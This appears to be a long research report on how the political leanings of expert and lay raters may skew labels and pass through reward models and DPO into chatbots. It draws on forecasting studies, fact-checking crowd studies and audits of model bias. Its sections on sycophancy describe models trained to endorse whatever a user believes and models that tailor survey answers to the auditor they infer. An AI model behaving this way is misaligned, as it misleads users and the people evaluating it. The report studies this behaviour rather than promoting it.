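Borjas and Breznau ran 883 models and found an effect in 88% of them, using a lenient threshold of P < 0.10. Auspurg and Brüderl also ran many models and found an effect in 4% of them. These percentages can't settle the dispute because all the models use the same 71 teams, and each side's models repeat choices that the other side rejects.

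The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *The new rule in economics* (2026), criticises Borjas and Breznau for marking results as significant at P < 0.10 in the paper and at P < 0.20 in the reply. But he also says that a noisy estimate is not the same as zero, and provides some evidence about the direction of an effect if nobody has selected it. The unadjusted gap of 0.05 is such an estimate. It is in the direction you would expect from the teams' politics, and the data are compatible with no effect or with one as large as 0.1. With only nine anti-immigration teams, no reanalysis is likely to narrow that range much.

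Neither side has conceded. The Institute for Replication, which publishes checks of social science research, has issued both the comment and the reply as discussion papers. The experiment neither establishes that researchers' politics shaped their results nor rules out a moderate effect.

The pro-immigration researchers may also not all have wanted the same answer. A reader of the blog post pointed out that some libertarians favour immigration partly because they hope it will reduce support for welfare programmes, so they would welcome a negative estimate. If many of the pro-immigration researchers thought this way, the study would understate any bias, but most were probably sociologists and political scientists who like both immigration and welfare.

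Commentators quickly took sides. Smith (2026), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Cite George Borjas*, treated the reanalysis as conclusive and the error it reported as the latest in a series by Borjas that all make immigration look bad. Breznau, in an interview for Dolan's *158 scientists used the same data, but their politics predicted the results* (2026), described some of the responses to the paper as politically motivated. He also said he had expected the link to disappear under testing, but was convinced by the 883 models. A company that wanted experts to judge whether immigration researchers are biased would have to recruit them from people already arguing about the question.

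Auspurg and Brüderl had earlier studied another project in which many teams analysed the same data. In *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed* (2021), they argued that the teams' results differed mainly because the research question was unclear, and that a precise question leaves only a narrow range of results. Raters may disagree for the same reason. If they are asked only whether a reply about immigration and welfare is accurate, they can choose which programmes, countries and years matter.

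### Forecasts that events can score

Nobody knows the true effect of immigration on support for welfare, so the 71 teams' results cannot show which researchers were more accurate. Political forecasts, however, can be checked against what happened. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected them for about 20 years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

According to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock recruited 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism and asked them for predictions inside and outside their own fields. By 2003 he had analysed more than 82,000 predictions. The Long Now Foundation (2007) gives the total as 28,000 forecasts. The two figures are consistent if experts gave a probability for each of about three possible outcomes per question.

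Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. A forecaster discriminates well if the events they consider likely happen much more often than those they consider unlikely. A standard formula combines the two:

average of (p − o)² = C − D + b(1 − b)

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. C measures poor calibration. It is the average squared difference between each stated probability and how often the events given that probability happened. D measures discrimination. It is the average squared difference between those frequencies and b, the share of all events that happened. Lower totals are better.

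Suppose an expert gives half the events a 90% chance and the other half a 10% chance, and 70% of the first half and 30% of the second half happen, so b is 0.5. The expert clearly knows something, but C and D are both 0.2² = 0.04, so they cancel out. The total is 0.25, the same score as someone who knew nothing and answered 50% every time. If the expert had said 70% and 30%, C would be zero and the total would be 0.21.

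In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock says his main finding was that political experts are seriously overconfident. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a summary of the book, that subject expertise raised experts' confidence more than their accuracy. Simple formulas that assumed recent trends would continue did better than the experts.

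Of the traits Tetlock examined, style of thinking best predicted who forecast well. Political ideology, a doctorate and past access to classified information did not explain the difference between good and bad forecasters. He called people who apply one big idea to everything "hedgehogs", and people who combine many small and sometimes conflicting pieces of information "foxes". Foxes were better at both calibration and discrimination.

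One reason was how they reacted to surprises. Tetlock calculated how far experts should have changed their minds when events went against their predictions. According to Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, foxes moved about 59% of that distance and hedgehogs only 19%, and in some exercises hedgehogs moved in the wrong direction. The criminologist in the earlier example should have gone from 80% to 63% after one unwelcome study of a gun law. A typical fox would have stopped at about 70% and a typical hedgehog at about 77%, so the hedgehog would need many more studies to be persuaded.

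This gives a company something to look for besides political affiliation. A committed libertarian and a committed socialist may both be hedgehogs, and a panel with one of each would be politically balanced without being especially accurate. Training people to think like foxes may be difficult, though. Tetlock also asked experts to imagine various ways the future might turn out, to try to make them more open-minded. According to *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, hedgehogs dismissed the scenarios and their scores didn't change, while foxes gave too much weight to unlikely scenarios, so their scores got worse.

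### Specialists and skilled generalists

Tetlock's experts also answered questions outside their fields, so his study compared specialists with well-informed non-specialists. The specialists had little advantage. Their extra knowledge may have helped them build a persuasive story about why one outcome was bound to happen.

Tetlock later worked on a project, sponsored by the US intelligence community, that identified unusually good forecasters, or "superforecasters". In the Knowledge at Wharton interview, he says the results suggested that forecasting talent can be spotted and cultivated in ways his earlier work had not discovered. Experts chosen for their credentials forecast poorly on average, but an organisation can instead choose people for their past accuracy, whatever their profession.

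A company could do the same with raters by asking for the probability that each reply is accurate, not only a yes or no. It could then score these probabilities on items with known answers and keep the raters who do well. But it may have few such items for contested empirical claims, because no single event will show whether a permit law reduced homicides, for example, the way an election result on a known date shows who won.

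Forecasting also requires different knowledge from rating. A skilled generalist can often forecast well by starting from how frequently similar events have happened. That method doesn't help much in rating a chatbot's sentence about research on concealed-carry laws, because the rater needs to know that most of the studies grouped different kinds of law together. Tetlock's results are a reason to distrust specialists' confident predictions, but much less reason to ignore what they know about existing studies.

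### How expert groups lean

Even if ideology doesn't predict who forecasts well, a company that recruits experts may end up with most of them on one political side. *The Social Science Monoculture Doubles Down* (2021), a psychologist's essay in Quillette, states that liberals outnumber conservatives almost 10 to 1 in university liberal arts departments. The essay is a polemic against this imbalance, and its figure covers only part of academia, so a company can't infer much from it about engineers, doctors or lawyers.

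The immigration experiment measured researchers' politics with a policy question instead of a political label. It asked whether their country of residence should relax its immigration laws, on a scale from 0 (make them tougher) to 6 (relax them). Nearly half chose 5 or 6, 7.7% chose 1 or 2, and nobody chose 0, so researchers who strongly favoured looser laws outnumbered those who favoured tougher ones by about six to one. Borjas and Breznau suspect that some researchers hid restrictive views because the organisers would see their answers. The researchers had also volunteered for a project about immigration, so they may not be typical of their disciplines.

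A 10-to-1 ratio puts 91% of a group on one side and 9% on the other, a difference of 82 percentage points. Under the rule in the first section, the group would have a gap of about 16 points on factual items if each expert's partisan gap were 20 points, but only about 4 if each expert's were 5. The ratio alone therefore doesn't show how many mistakes a group makes.

A group of experts can become politically one-sided without any of them misreading a study. People who care about poverty may be more likely to study sociology, and people who care about property rights may be more likely to study business. Students who dislike a department's politics may leave, and departments may discriminate in hiring.

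A group can also appear to shift politically when the parties around it shift. Sociologists writing in the magazine Contexts criticized the argument that discrimination has made American professors more liberal since 1989. They said it ignored changes on the political right. In 2001, 53% of Republicans believed that humans are causing climate change, but by 2016 only 43% did, although the evidence had grown stronger. A climate scientist who believed this throughout would have ended up further from the average Republican.

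This example also shows why a group's political lean does not prove that its judgments are wrong. On human-caused climate change, the evidence supports a belief that is now more common on the left, so a group that knows the evidence will look left-leaning on that question. Replacing some of its members with people who reject the evidence would make the group more politically balanced but less accurate.

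The more serious risk in a one-sided group is that its members make the same mistakes. Suppose 100 experts each estimate the effect of a policy, with a typical error of 10 percentage points. If their errors are independent, most of them cancel out, and the average of all 100 estimates has a typical error of only 1 point. But if the experts had the same teachers, read the same journals and find the same conclusions appealing, their errors will be correlated. For n experts whose individual error is σ and whose errors have a correlation of r with each other, the typical error of the average is

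σ√(r + (1 − r)/n)

With r = 0.3, the typical error for 100 experts is 5.5 points, and using a million experts would reduce it only slightly. Even if each expert was careful, near-unanimous agreement among them would be less reassuring than it looks.

The psychologist Alice Eagly argues that scientists of every political outlook follow shared rules and publish their methods, so that others expose bias "sooner or later". Heterodox Academy, which campaigns for a wider range of viewpoints in universities, quotes her argument but doubts that these corrections work well enough when nearly everyone in a field agrees politically. The dispute over the 71 teams gives some support to both views. Auspurg and Brüderl could check the analysis within months because the data were public, but they also had a reason to check it. Researchers may take much longer to check a result that everyone in their field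 finds congenial.

The blind reviews in the immigration experiment suggest one way to catch problems earlier. Other participants scored each team's research design from a description of its methods, without knowing the team or its results, so they could not favour a design because they liked what it found. Moderate teams averaged 0.35 standard deviations above the mean, anti-immigration teams 0.03 above and pro-immigration teams 0.33 below, though Borjas and Breznau caution that an unconventional design can still be the better one. A company could likewise have its own experts assess a study's methods before they learn its results.

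## How raters' political leanings pass into a trained model

If most expert raters share the same side's politics, they may tilt a chatbot further than members of the public would, even if each expert is less biased. A reward model pools all the raters' choices, so opposing biases largely cancel but shared ones add up. Training can therefore turn a slight majority among raters into a heavy slant in the chatbot. Tests on real models support the direction of this effect, but chatbots also pick up political leanings from other sources.

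### From one choice to a trained chatbot

Suppose a rater compares two answers, A and B. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, model the choice of a biased rater with a formula that can be written for politics as

probability of choosing A = σ(q + b × d)

Here q is how much better A seems than B on its merits, and d is how much further left A slants than B. The rater's political pull, b, is positive for people on the left and negative for people on the right. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability, much like the normal curve in the first section. If the answers are equally good and A slants one unit further left, a left-wing rater with a pull of 0.5 chooses A 62% of the time.

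Engineers then fit a reward model to all the raters' choices together, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score. If a share p of raters chose answer A over answer B, A's score minus B's is ln(p/(1 − p)). The method uses no information about who the raters were or whether they chose A for its accuracy or its politics.

In the last step, engineers train the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The penalty is β times a measure of how far the two models' answers differ. The best possible solution to this problem has a simple form:

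new odds of A against B = old odds × exp(score gap / β)

A smaller β lets training move the chatbot further from the starting model. Substituting the score gap shows that training multiplies the chatbot's odds by the raters' odds, p/(1 − p), raised to the power 1/β. The chatbot's odds are therefore multiplied by the raters' odds when β = 1, and by the tenth power of the raters' odds when β = 0.1. Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, using a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO), which is designed to reach the same solution.

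### Mild partisans on one side, strong partisans on both

Experts who are individually less biased than lay raters can still skew comparisons more if more of them lean the same way. Suppose two answers are equally good but one unit apart in slant. One company hires experts with a pull of 0.5 (the log-odds, per unit of slant, of choosing the answer that favours their side), and 80% of them are on the same side. Another hires lay raters with a pull of 1.0, split 55 to 45. Experts on the larger side choose their favoured slant 62.2% of the time, and those on the smaller side choose it 37.8% of the time, so that slant wins 57.3% of all comparisons (0.8 × 62.2% + 0.2 × 37.8%). The same calculation for the lay raters gives 52.3%.

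| Pool | Pull of each rater | Split | Favoured slant wins | Score gap | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.5 | 80–20 | 57.3% | 0.30 | 19 |
| Lay raters | 1.0 | 55–45 | 52.3% | 0.09 | 2.5 |
| Evenly split | any | 50–50 | 50% | 0 | 1 |

Training on the experts' choices would take a chatbot from giving the two answers equally often to giving the favoured one 95% of the time. Training on the lay raters' choices would raise it to only 72%, even though the lay raters are individually more biased.

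For modest pulls, the score gap is roughly the individual pull multiplied by the difference between the two sides' shares, which gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for the experts and 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.1 for the lay raters. The first section's rule for pool lean has the same form. The split also limits how large the gap can get. If every lay rater always voted for their own side, the favoured slant would win 55% of comparisons and its odds would rise by a factor of 7.4, well below the experts' factor of 19.

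These numbers are invented, and the pull of 0.5 is generous to the experts, since studies give little reason to think that numeracy or education halves a person's bias. If the experts had the same pull as the lay raters, an 80–20 pool would multiply the odds by about 300.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that the shift is small when the starting model already gives one kind of answer almost every time. If the model gave the favoured slant only 1% of the time, multiplying the odds by the experts' factor of 19 would raise that to 16%.

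### When the lay pool is no longer safer

The two answers in this case are equally good, so expert knowledge doesn't help raters choose between them. Suppose instead that one answer is correct but the larger political side of each pool dislikes it. If politics had no influence, the experts would pick it 65% of the time and the lay raters 52%. With the same political pulls and splits as before, the experts pick it in 57.5% of comparisons and the lay raters in only 49.3%. Training on the experts' choices multiplies the odds that the model gives the correct answer by about 20, while training on the lay raters' choices cuts those odds by a quarter.

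The expert pool needs more knowledge than the lay pool to overcome its political lean. For the correct answer to win, the experts would have to pick it about 58% of the time with politics set aside, compared with 53% for the lay raters. That is a modest requirement on a question the experts have studied, but they may not meet it when the evidence is thin.

The calculation also depends on the same mix of people rating every topic. In a lay pool that is evenly split overall but can choose its tasks, raters on the left might take 80% of the gun items and raters on the right 80% of the immigration items. The odds on each topic would then shift by a factor of about 300, in opposite directions. An audit that averaged over the two topics would find no lean.

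Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the risk of political bias is greater when people rate responses to their own prompts, as when a chatbot's users grade its replies. These raters tend to share whatever belief the prompt expresses, so no raters with the opposite belief offset their pull. With a pull of 1.0, the answer that agrees with the user wins 73% of comparisons, and in theory its odds rise by a factor of about 22,000. The chatbot then learns sycophancy, meaning that it endorses what each user already believes, even if the pool of raters is politically balanced. Shapira and colleagues add that raters may also reward agreement because it feels supportive, even when they do not share the belief.

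Balancing the rater pool politically does not correct mistakes that both sides make. In the original gun experiment, a participant with average political views was much more likely to read the table correctly when it showed a ban failing. If raters had no other bias, a shared bias of 0.3 towards the answer that bans fail would multiply the odds of that answer by about 20, roughly as much as the one-sided expert pool did.

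No analysis of the votes alone can detect a bias that all raters share. Ferrara and colleagues prove that if every rater's bias towards a feature rises and the real value of that feature falls by the same amount, the probability of every vote stays the same. A company can therefore use votes to compare raters' biases, but not to measure their average bias. For that it needs an outside standard, such as items whose answers it knows.

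### Tests with planted and real biases

The formulas describe an ideal case with unlimited data and perfect training. Shapira and colleagues tested whether the formulas predict the direction of change in practice. They took questions with known answers, added a user's wrong guess, and had a model write 64 responses that endorsed the guess and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsing responses a higher average score on about 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then sampled several new responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As they sampled more responses, the selected response was sycophantic more often on the prompts where endorsing responses had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

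Ferrara and colleagues planted biases of known size. They signed each of a large set of chatbot answers with a first name that Americans associate with women or men and with Black or white people. Sixty simulated annotators, in three groups of 20, then voted on pairs of answers. All three groups tended to favour women's names, but one group leaned the opposite way from the other two on race.

Before training, a small language model put about half its probability on women's names and about half on names associated with Black people. After DPO, those shares rose to 96% and 99%. Because raters disagreed over race, the pull visible in their votes was 0.70, smaller than the true average of 1.13, but the model still ended up almost entirely on one side. This fits the arithmetic, since at β = 0.1 even a score gap of 0.70 multiplies the odds by about 1,100. Raters' leanings may therefore partly cancel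 out without visibly changing the finished chatbot.

Ferrara and colleagues propose a correction called BA-DPO (bias-adjusted DPO), which requires the developer to name the unwanted feature. During training, it estimates how strongly raters favour that feature and gives less weight to votes that the bias would explain. It removed 81–95% of the shift towards the favoured names in the two models they tested most fully. Tracking each annotator separately hardly changed the result, because a chatbot has no information about who voted and can pick up only the bias of the pool.

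The results with real people were less clear-cut. In a public dataset of 30,847 judgments by 227 annotators, the pull toward longer answers and the pull toward formatting, such as headings, were both almost exactly 1. DPO made the small model's answers a third longer, from 289 to 385 tokens (word fragments) on average, but barely changed how often it used formatting. Two equally strong preferences had very different effects, so the formula is a poor guide to the size of a shift. BA-DPO removed about half of the extra length.

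None of these experiments concerned politics, and a political version would be harder to run. A program can count words, but a person or another AI model has to judge slant, and the judge's own political leanings then affect the correction. The developer must also decide how much slant the chatbot should have, which Ferrara and colleagues call a normative decision. A correction that simply removed left-wing slant would make the chatbot less accurate on human-caused climate change.

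### Whose opinions chatbots reflect

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) made an influential early attempt to compare a chatbot's politics with those of its raters. They gave nine language models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans and compared the answers with those of 60 demographic groups. Some of the models had only learned to predict text (base models), and others had also been trained on human feedback. The table shows how closely two OpenAI models matched various groups, where 1 is a perfect match.

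| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (feedback-trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The feedback-trained model matched all of these groups less well, but its match with liberals and people on high incomes declined least. It also put more than 99% of its probability on a single option for most questions, including approval of Joe Biden, while real liberals are more divided. Training that turns raters' small majorities into large ones would produce this pattern, although other features of training could too.

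Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups OpenAI's models matched best resembled the annotators described in an earlier OpenAI paper. Those annotators were mostly young, Southeast Asian or white, and college-educated, and almost none were 65 or older. The researchers caution that the resemblance may be a coincidence, because OpenAI had not disclosed the data or annotators used for its commercial models. People over 65 were also a poor match for the base models, which were trained without annotators' ratings. A feedback-trained model from AI21 Labs stayed close to the base models' pattern.

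More recent chatbots still lean towards Democrats on average. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six leading models on 1,540 Pew questions. Their answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on 57–63% of all the questions, and on 75–82% of the 293 that most divided the parties. The paper argues that part of this lean is sycophancy, because the models infer what kind of person gives a chatbot a political questionnaire and answer to suit that person. If so, a survey of a chatbot's opinions partly measures how it adjusts its answers for researchers.

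Reward models should show raters' influence more directly, since engineers fit them to the ratings. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, used three public reward models to score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. All three models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average, and the gap was larger for the larger models. But Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven public reward models on survey questions and found that they best matched people from the American South with less formal education. They matched people with more extreme political views, on either side, less well.

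Two of the reward models, UltraRM and one from the OpenAssistant project, appear to be in both studies. The same model can therefore look left-wing on paired slogans and closer to the views of less-educated Southerners on a survey. Neither result measures bias on contested empirical claims, because most of the items mix facts with values or have no correct answer.

### Leanings that come from elsewhere

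Fulay and colleagues also trained reward models on data meant to contain only truths and falsehoods, such as science questions and facts from Wikipedia, with no human preferences involved. They removed the little political content they found. In 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and model size, the resulting reward model still scored left-leaning statements higher. The lean was strong on climate, energy and labour unions, and reversed on taxes. Fulay and colleagues found that differences in writing style explained little of the lean, and they left the cause open. *Large Means Left* (2025) later found that larger chatbots, too, leaned further left in their answers on German politics.

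A model's political leaning may come from the text it is trained on before anyone rates its answers. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, classified samples from the training data of three families of open models. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, with ratios from 1.7 to 1 up to 6.3 to 1. In the preference data of one family, OLMo 3, the ratio was 4.5 to 1. The OLMo 3 base model already leaned the same way as the finished versions, and later training mostly made its positions firmer.

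Across eight policy areas, the positions in the training text and in the models' answers had an average correlation of 0.88. With only eight areas, this can't establish causation. It also leaves Fulay's puzzle partly unsolved. Fulay and colleagues built their truth-trained reward models on Pythia, a model family whose training text contains 2.5 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. But Pythia was the one family in which Ceron and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between text and answers.

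*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) likewise found that base models' policy recommendations leaned left, though less than those of finished chatbots. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) offers stronger evidence, because its researchers trained reward models from different base models on the same preference data. The reward models' values still differed in ways that matched the base models. A company that replaced all its raters would therefore not remove the part of the lean that comes from the base model.

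A lean that appears after the base model stage may not come from raters' comparisons. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, asked models to fact-check identical claims from people with different jobs. Starting from the same base model, one public training recipe made the model slightly more doubtful of people in lower-status jobs, while Meta's recipe did not. In another model trained with much the same public recipe, the change happened while it was learning to imitate example conversations, before it was trained on any preference data. The effect was under one percentage point and did not concern party politics, but it shows why comparing a base model with a finished chatbot cannot isolate raters' influence.

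*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that companies' goal of training chatbots to be helpful, honest and harmless favours principles that people on the left hold more often, regardless of who rates the answers. This could explain part of the general lean, but it fits less well with the reversal on taxes, or with Santurkar and colleagues' finding that otherwise liberal models matched conservatives on religion.

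The most direct way to test whether raters' politics affect a model is to train models on feedback from different political groups and compare them. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) did this with liberal and conservative participants. Models trained on liberals' feedback scored 5.0 percentage points better on measures of emotional awareness and toxicity than those trained on conservatives' feedback. So the politics of a rater pool, or something correlated with them, can affect a model. But those measures concern tone, and do not show whether the two groups' feedback would produce different answers about the effects of gun laws or immigration.

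## Expert and lay labels compared on political claims

Researchers have compared expert and lay labels on the same items mostly using news articles, because platforms such as Facebook wanted to know whether ordinary users could do the work of professional fact-checkers. In some of these studies, a small group of lay raters does about as well as one fact-checker, and in others it does much worse. But the studies treat fact-checkers' judgments as the correct answers, so they can't show whether the fact-checkers are biased.

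### Crowds and fact-checkers on the same articles

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) used 207 articles selected by Facebook's software, mostly because they seemed likely to be false or were spreading widely. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article for up to 30 minutes. The lay raters were 1,128 Americans from Mechanical Turk. Each rated 20 articles from the headline and opening lines, spending about 36 seconds per article, and half also saw the publisher's name. The researchers simulated small crowds by drawing politically balanced groups from the people who had rated each article.

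The three fact-checkers often disagreed. Their accuracy scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.62, with 0.69 on the 98 non-political articles and 0.56 on the 109 political ones. All three put an article in the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) only 49% of the time. Among lay raters who saw the publisher's name, the average score of a crowd of eight correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, and a crowd of 22 reached 0.66. Allen and colleagues concluded that a small, balanced crowd can match professional fact-checkers, at a cost of about $0.90 per article for ten raters.

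*Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) reached the opposite conclusion. The researchers chose 135 popular articles from low-quality news sites that leaned left, leaned right or had no clear leaning. Fact-checkers and about 90 American adults rated each article within 72 hours of publication, and the researchers treated the fact-checkers' most common verdict as correct. *A Modest Ox* (Sanderson and Tucker, 2021), by two of the same researchers, reports that randomly chosen crowds and politically balanced crowds both matched that verdict less than 63% of the time. A single fact-checker matched the other fact-checkers' most common verdict 72.8% of the time.

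Sanderson and Tucker suggest three reasons for the difference. Their articles all came from sites known for false stories, whereas Facebook's selection included mainstream news, which lay people may find easier to judge. Many of Facebook's articles were also months or years old, so others had already established whether they were true. Finally, Sanderson and Tucker's raters received the full article instead of the headline and opening lines.

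The two teams also scored their crowds differently, as Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) point out in *Informed Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation*. Allen's team compared the crowd with the average of several fact-checkers but compared each fact-checker with only one other. An average is less noisy than a single person's score, so it is easier to match. If three fact-checkers' scores have a correlation of ρ with one another, and a crowd has a correlation of c with each of them, its correlation with their average is

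c × √(3 / (1 + 2ρ))

With ρ = 0.62, the square root is 1.16, so the larger crowd's 0.66 corresponds to about 0.57 against a single fact-checker, below the 0.62 that another fact-checker achieves. On political articles, ρ is 0.56 and the square root is 1.19. Allen's team found that crowds agreed with the fact-checkers about equally well on both kinds of article, so the same 0.66 would correspond to about 0.55, almost equal to the 0.56 that another fact-checker achieves. The crowd comes closer to matching a fact-checker on politics because the fact-checkers agree less with each other there.

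Resnick and colleagues ran a larger study with 368 articles, most of them taken from the other two projects. They later revised the paper as *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021). For each article and each version of the task, they collected ratings from 18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives on Mechanical Turk. Four experienced journalists rated the same articles after doing their own research. The researchers scored every group by how well it predicted the ratings of one journalist outside the group.

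A group of about eight lay raters who only read the article predicted a journalist's ratings as accurately as another journalist did, but even all 54 together were less accurate than two journalists. When lay raters had to search for evidence first, a group of about 15 was as accurate as three journalists.

| Study | Articles | Lay raters | Political balance | Agreement among professionals | Lay performance |
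|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen and colleagues | 207 | 1,128 in total | Crowds balanced by party | r = 0.62 | r = 0.66 with the professionals' average (22 raters) |
| Godel and colleagues | 135 | About 90 per article | Random crowds and balanced crowds | 72.8% match | Below 63% match |
| Resnick and colleagues | 368 | 54 per article in each version | Equal thirds: liberal, moderate, conservative | r = 0.65 | 8 raters equal one journalist; 15 who search equal three |

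In a 2024 review of this literature, Martel and colleagues concluded that crowds of as few as 20 people produce ratings that correlate with those of professionals, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Crowding Out Falsehoods*. Democrats and Republicans are each more likely to flag the other side's content as misleading, but these biases largely cancel out in a balanced crowd. This is as much a reason to balance a panel of experts as a panel of laypeople.

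### When experts write the answer key

In Resnick's study, liberal raters agreed with the journalists much more than conservative raters did. After searching for evidence, a group of about seven liberals predicted a journalist's ratings as well as three other journalists could. A group of eighteen conservatives could not predict them as well as two journalists in any version of the task. Allen's team likewise found that Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did.

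Liberal raters may have been more accurate. But if journalists lean left and make some of the same mistakes as liberal raters, the liberals would score better even if both groups were equally accurate. Agreement with journalists can't distinguish between these explanations.

In an invented example, one expert writes the answer key for a set of true-or-false claims. For half of the claims the truth suits the left, and the expert labels 90% of these correctly. For the other half the truth suits the right, and the expert labels 70% correctly. Four other people then rate the claims, and researchers mark their ratings against the key. If each person's mistakes are independent of the expert's within each half, the scores are as follows.

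| Rater | Right when the truth suits the left | Right when it suits the right | True accuracy | Agreement with the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with the same lean | 90% | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| Expert with no lean | 80% | 80% | 80% | 68% |
| Left-leaning lay rater | 85% | 65% | 75% | 67% |
| Right-leaning lay rater | 65% | 85% | 75% | 63% |

The two experts are equally accurate, as are the two lay raters, but the expert who shares the key-writer's lean gets a better score, and the left-leaning lay rater scores four points higher than the other. These gaps could be larger in practice, because people who read the same news sources tend to be wrong about the same claims. A company that keeps only the raters who match its experts would slowly select for its experts' politics.

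Republicans in Allen's study agreed with the fact-checkers less than Democrats did, even about non-political articles, so bias about political claims cannot account for all of the difference between the two groups. The sample was also not nationally representative, so these Republicans may have been unusual.

Experts can agree closely and still share a bias. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (2023) compared the fact-checkers Snopes and PolitiFact and, after some adjustments, found only one conflicting verdict among the 749 claims that both had checked. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) found that The Washington Post and PolitiFact almost always agreed on whether Donald Trump's statements were true, but only moderately on how deceptive they were. The Post had not checked 22.6% of the statements that PolitiFact had checked.

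These organisations agree with each other far more than the fact-checkers in the crowd studies did, probably in part because they choose what to check. They can pick claims with a definite answer, whereas Allen's fact-checkers had to rate whatever Facebook supplied. But political bias can also affect which claims they pick. Two organisations could agree on every verdict and still both check one party's false statements more often than the other's. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports partisan imbalances in what both experts and crowds check.

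### Ways around the problem

A company can avoid relying on its experts' opinions by using questions whose answers come from an independent source, such as the official immigrant share in the Dutch survey. Anyone can check such an answer, but most of what chatbots write about immigration goes beyond a single official figure. Forecasts like those Tetlock collected can eventually be checked against what happened, but that can take years.

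Balancing items by political direction, as Stolp and colleagues did, only works if the answers used as the standard are sound. The sites in Godel's study were also chosen from both political sides, but journalists supplied the verdicts, and if they were harder on right-leaning sites, the balance would not have corrected for it. The experiments on judges and economists avoided this problem because their design needed no correct answer.

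Another option is to have experts from opposing political sides write the key separately and keep only the items on which they agree. This removes many one-sided mistakes, but it also removes the hardest items. Allen's study gives an idea of how much easier the rest would be. Given one true article and one that was not, the crowd rated the true one higher in 90–92% of pairs when the fact-checkers had been unanimous about the articles, and in 74–78% when they had not. A company that tests raters only on agreed items will therefore overestimate how well they do on contested ones.

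### Knowledge, reflection and searching for evidence

In Allen's study, people who scored higher on a political knowledge test agreed more with the fact-checkers, as did people who scored higher on a test of careful thinking that used problems with tempting wrong answers. Both results held among Democrats and among Republicans. If knowledge or careful thinking mainly helped people defend their side, higher-scoring Republicans should have agreed less with the fact-checkers, at least if the fact-checkers lean left as critics say.

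Higher agreement does not imply a smaller partisan gap, because agreement can rise equally on articles that suit a rater's politics and articles that don't, as accuracy did with numeracy in Stagnaro's experiment. The study also does not isolate the effect of education, though two thirds of its lay raters had at least a bachelor's degree.

Selecting the raters who scored in the top half on either test did not significantly improve a crowd of 26, because averaging had already removed most individual mistakes, but it roughly halved the number of people needed to reach the fact-checkers' level of agreement. Godel's team found a similarly modest advantage for crowds with high political knowledge, which matched the fact-checkers' verdict 64% of the time, slightly more often than other crowds. A computer model that combined the ratings of ten such people reached 68%, close to the 69.4% a single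 fact-checker achieved on the same articles.

Annotation companies often have only one to three people rate each item, so they can't rely on averaging as much as these researchers did, and choosing better raters matters more.

Asking raters to look for evidence changed their ratings more than selecting the raters did. Resnick's team tested three versions of the task. In the first, people read the article and rated it. In the second, they also had to search the web and paste a link to the best evidence they found. In the third, they looked at links that liberals and conservatives had found in the second version. The table shows the correlation between the liberals' average rating of an article and the conservatives' average.

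| Articles | No search | Own search | Other people's links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's political articles | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Facebook's other articles | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Articles from Godel's project | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Searching brought the two sides closer together where they had been furthest apart. Crowds in both search versions also agreed more with the journalists. Large crowds did better when people ran their own searches than when they read shared links, probably because people who read the same links make the same mistakes. However, more people failed the entry quiz when the task included searching, since its instructions were longer, so those who remained may have been more diligent from the start.

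In five other experiments, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2024) found that searching online to evaluate false news articles made people more likely to believe them. Tech Policy Press' *New research suggests online search can increase belief in misinformation* reports an 18% increase even for articles that were several months old. The researchers attribute the effect to "data voids", topics on which a search returns mostly low-quality sites that repeat the false story. *Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news* found that encouraging people to search increased belief in both true and false articles.

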